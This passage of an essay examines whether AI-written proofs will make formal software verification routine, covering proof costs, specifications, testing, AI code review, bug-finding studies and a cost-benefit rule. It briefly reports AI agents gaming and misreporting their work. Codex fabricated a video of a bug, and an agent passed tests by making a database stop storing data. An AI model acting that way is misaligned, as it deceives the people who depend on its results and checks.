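2. AI-written code needs more assurance than human reviewers can give.
3. People can state the properties they want more easily than they can review the code.
4. Verification will therefore become ordinary practice.

Kleppmann also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, but Lean's kernel bugs in the summer of 2026 showed that this was too optimistic. De Moura has since announced that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and since October users have been able to recheck a project with all five by running `lake check --paranoid`.

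### Cheap proofs and large programs

Proofs have become cheaper, as Kleppmann expected. Proofs about small programs now cost cents, and Anthropic and Theorem needed only weeks to produce their proofs about 123 compiled libraries.

The main reason for doubt is size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to verification, estimates from the limited data on seL4 and similar work that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, n lines take

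20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

If the effort of verification grows with the square of a program's length, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so it would take 16 million times as much effort as seL4 did. Making proofs ten times cheaper would let a team verify a program only about three times as long for the same money, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

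The rule may be too pessimistic for programs with clear internal boundaries. If a team can divide 100,000 lines into ten components and verify each one separately, the estimate falls from 2,000 person-years to 10 × 20 = 200, plus the work of connecting the components. But the agents in Vero got stuck on this kind of connection, the invariants that many specifications share. In May, an MIT thesis by Yao (2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

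### Code that nobody reads

There is a strong case that software needs more than human review. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argues that people stop reading AI-written code carefully once it is right most of the time. Careful reading can also miss serious bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the cryptographic library OpenSSL that exposed private data, survived two years of code review.

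An agent's own evidence is not a good substitute. The programmer Dan Luu recounts in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that he asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex supplied a convincing video of the program before and after the change, but it had faked the bug in an artificial browser environment.

These failures show that AI-written code needs an independent check, but the check need not be a proof. In a later experiment, described in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had agents implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust under 26 different instructions. Some named a formal tool, such as Lean or Verus, others named a testing method, and one just said "Make no mistakes". Luu averaged 80 runs for each instruction and level of effort, and counted how often the program passed every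 hidden test. No instruction did dramatically better than the rest, and giving no extra instruction did well above average. Agents that used formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties.

Someone without expertise named a technique and left the agent to choose the theorems, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an engineer who knows which theorem to ask for could achieve. Kleppmann's argument therefore depends heavily on whether people can state the right properties.

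### Stating properties and reading code

Kleppmann's support for this premise is too weak for the argument. He says that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. But now that AI systems write the proofs, the relevant comparison is between writing a specification and reading the code, or paying another AI system to read it.

Sceptics reply that most everyday software has no stable specification, because requirements change and many of them concern what users notice or what outside services do. The essay on cyber resilience predicts that AI will help people write specifications, but adds that "we need to know what we want".

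Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version of RealWorld written entirely in Lean. RealWorld is a blogging site that programmers build to compare languages and tools. Although Lean is designed for proofs, most of the site's requirements take the form of tests in two official suites, and Lean proves only a few properties of the code. The author judges the app "somewhat" ready for production and "partly" correct by construction.

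The sceptics' objection applies more to complete specifications than to single properties. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from those specific to one program, such as the rule that every voter can vote only once. Programmers don't have to write a new specification of memory safety for each program. The voting rule does have to be written for its program, but it is short and may stay the same through many redesigns of the website. Kleppmann's premise is plausible for properties like these, but much less so for a full description of what a website should do.

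### De Moura's verified stack

De Moura proposes starting with the layers that other software depends on: cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers, network protocols, compilers and runtimes. He wants free, open-source versions of each, with proofs. An ordinary application could then use verified components even if nobody verified the application itself. The plan avoids much of the sceptics' objection, because many of these components follow published standards.

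He also argues that verified components are easier to combine. Binary search requires a sorted array, and a verified sorting function guarantees one, so the two theorems together prove that sorting and then searching is safe. Separate tests of the two functions would not establish this. The benefit is limited to properties the theorems cover, so two verified components could still use too much memory together.

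Proofs could also speed up development by letting agents optimize code safely. Someone first writes a simple program whose correctness is obvious, and an agent then writes a faster one and proves that the two always agree. For reversing a list, the simple version could be:

```lean
def slowRev : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => slowRev xs ++ [x]
```

Adding an element to the end of a list means copying everything before it, so `slowRev` takes about n²/2 steps for n elements, while the earlier function `revAcc` takes about n. For 10,000 elements, that is 50 million steps against 10,000. Once Lean has accepted a proof that `revAcc xs []` equals `slowRev xs` for every list, people can run `revAcc` and need to read only `slowRev`.

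Agents optimized lean-zip in much the same way, and had to preserve the theorem that decompression reverses compression. After each change, Lean checked the proof and benchmarks measured the speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that a Rust implementation needed 5.77 seconds to compress a 212 MB test set, while lean-zip needed only 4.57. Some libraries were faster than either, and lean-zip used more memory, which its theorem does not limit.

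FizzBuzz is a more extreme case. The program counts upward and prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Gopinathan's *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (2026) describes how agents wrote and tuned 1,053 lines of x86 assembly for it, with one Lean theorem covering every byte of the output on up to 64 threads. The new program's slowest run produced 334 gigabytes per second, compared with the previous record of 224. It also beat the fastest human-written program on the same machine.

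Agents can also find large speed-ups without proofs. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports gains of 2 to 20 times from agents working with benchmarks and other constraints. A proof adds protection against a fast version that is subtly wrong. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed its tests. Requiring a proof that data written to the database can be read back would have ruled this out.

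De Moura concluded from lean-zip that AI capability was no longer the barrier to verified software, and that the remaining work was on the verification platform. Agents later left many theorems unproved on AEGIS and Vero, which suggests that his conclusion was premature.

### Galois and the limits of patching

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, makes the case on security grounds. It begins with Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models and need only one exploitable bug, so defenders have to find them all.

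Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and its developers fix 95. If attackers have an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other five, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one.

Evidence from Google supports the worry that any one search misses many bugs. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that look for vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Further experiments put the overlap nearer 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one of the tools could find.

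Fixing the bugs is another difficulty. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reported that Microsoft was struggling to keep up with the discoveries. AI-written fixes are also often poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved.

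Proofs do not get rid of this work. Trying to verify faulty code uncovers bugs that somebody has to fix. Galois calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", but that holds only for the properties proved, and only until someone changes the code. Attackers can also target unverified components.

Part of the answer is that Galois wants to start with critical components, such as memory isolation and access control. If a verified barrier separates an image decoder from a user's passwords, a bug in the decoder does less harm. The company is also cautious about what AI systems can do so far, and its *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* calls for tests that include concurrency, ambiguous specifications and code that keeps changing.

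### Testing, safer languages and AI review

A team that wants fewer bugs has cheaper options than proof, and each leaves different errors possible.

| Method | What people must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | inputs and their correct answers | bugs on all other inputs |
| Fuzzing and random testing | a way to recognize a wrong result | bugs on inputs the tool never tries |
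| Memory-safe language | a program in that language | logic errors, and faults in the compiler or in unsafe code |
| AI code review | the source code | missed bugs and false alarms |
| Machine-checked proof | a specification and a program model | faults in the specification, the model or the rest of the trusted base |

Random testing works best when a second program can supply the right answer. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives the example of an old bug in Rust's `regex` library. The pattern `.abb|b` should match all of `zabb`, but the library returned only `b`. Comparing the library with a slow, simple matcher would reveal the mistake as soon as a test tried that input. That matcher could also serve as the specification for a proof, so a team that builds one for testing has already done part of the verification. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* recommends stopping at testing. It argues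 that theorem provers are too rigid to be economical at scale, and suggests having language models write down their assumptions about the code and then fuzz-testing those assumptions.

Memory-safe languages are probably the strongest rival to formal verification. The essay on cyber resilience attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, and safe Rust prevents most such errors without a separate proof for each program. Drescher (2026) notes in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that attention shifts to bugs in a program's logic as these languages spread.

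AI review can look for logic bugs without a formal specification, but it produces false alarms. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found that language models regularly reported bugs in correct programs. When the models edited programs repeatedly, they damaged correct ones at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones.

### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compared four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's intended rules, often without causing a crash. The researchers used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed, from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the old source code and tried each method three times per bug:

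- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a step that fails points to a possible bug.
- In fuzzing, the model helps to write the tests and the checks on their results.
- In symbolic execution, an engine follows the program with symbols in place of inputs, and looks for values that would break a rule.

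A method got credit only if it produced an input that made the old and corrected programs behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the bug broke. The table combines results from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, and Antipov (2026), *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
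|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best. The model also found the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. With only 21 bugs, the differences between code review and informal proofs are too small to rank them. Newer models found more bugs in code review without the rule, from one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Some of that gain may come from recall, since the newer models had memorized information about some of the old bugs.

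The researchers also used informal proofs on current software, and according to Antipov they found more than 100 faults in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One fault came from the rule that a certain pointer is never zero. The verifier applied this rule even when a program compared only the pointer's lowest 32 bits, which can all be zero when the full 64-bit pointer is not, as with the value 2³². *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes another discovery, a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after freeing it.

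The study did not test machine-checked proofs. No kernel checks an informal proof, so a model can conclude that faulty code is correct. Without the rule that the old code broke, informal proofs missed 13 of the 21 bugs. If the formal model of the program was accurate, a formal proof that the old code obeyed that rule could not have succeeded for any of them. Every program in the benchmark had a known bug, so the results don't show how well any method can confirm that correct code is correct. In another comparison, category.xyz reports that formal verification found bugs in the Monad blockchain's software that frontier models had missed in its trials.

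The most useful result for Kleppmann's argument is that supplying the rule raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21 and for code review from 11 to 20. Writing down what a program must do therefore helps even if nobody proves that the program does it. This weakens the case for proof in ordinary projects, because a team can get much of the benefit of a specification by giving it to an AI reviewer.

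### Missing tools and slow adoption

In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (2019), Wayne considered two common answers, that proofs cost too much and that a website doesn't need to be as reliable as an airplane. He found both partly true but thought they didn't explain much. Cheaper proofs address only the first, and practical obstacles remain.

Tweag (2026) expects teams to want the program in one language and the proofs in another, and finds no mature system for this. Aeneas supports this approach for part of Rust. The situation is much worse for older languages. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, exists in many incompatible versions, and each needs its own mathematical description before anyone can prove anything about programs written in it.

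Verified software can also exist for years without many users. The essay on cyber resilience cites miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Most programs kept using OpenSSL, partly because switching would have meant rewriting the code that called it. CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because it leaves out optimizations that nobody has verified. AI agents could help with both problems by writing compatible interfaces and proving more optimizations correct. They will do less for organizations that are slow to install even urgent security fixes.

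Interest is growing. De Moura counted more than 200,000 users of Lean's programming environment in February 2026, and slides from Lean listed more than 250,000 installations in June. But these figures include mathematicians and students, and don't measure how much verified code companies run.

### When verification is worth its cost

Kleppmann's economic reasoning leads to a simple rule: verify a program when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the specification, the proof and their upkeep. Over T years, that means

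T × p × L > S + P + T × M.

Here p is the yearly chance of a harmful bug that the proof would prevent and cheaper methods would miss, and L is the loss from such a bug. S is the cost of the specification, P is the cost of the proof, and M is the yearly cost of keeping both up to date.

The two examples below use invented numbers. One is a cryptographic library used in many products, and the other is the page where a small shop displays its goods.

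| Over five years | Cryptographic library | Shop's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a harmful bug | 1.2% | 50% |
| Loss from such a bug | $50 million | $2,000 |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **$3 million** | **$5,000** |
| Specification | $300,000 | $2,700 |
| Proof | $100,000 | $50 |
| Upkeep | $500,000 | $10,800 |
| **Total cost** | **$900,000** | **$13,550** |

Cheap proofs make the library worth verifying, but not the shop's page. If the library's proof cost $3 million, like the estimate for seL4, the total would be $3.8 million and verification would not pay. Even a free proof would save the shop only $50, because nearly all of the cost is in writing the specification and revising it whenever the page changes. The shop might still verify the function that calculates refunds, which is small and rarely changes.

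The hardest number to estimate is p. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondered, in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important. They probably aren't for the shop's page, but ordinary use is a poor guide for the library because attackers deliberately look for inputs that nobody else would try.

The result of the rule also depends on whose losses count. If the library's maintainers would bear only 5% of the damage, they would be spending $900,000 to avoid an expected loss of $150,000, so they have no financial reason to verify it even though its users would gain $2.1 million overall. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but don't solve it, because someone still has to pay for the specification and upkeep. The essay on cyber resilience therefore suggests that outside funders pay to verify widely used programs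 of fewer than 200,000 lines, such as SQLite and zlib, and plan from the beginning how users will adopt the verified versions.
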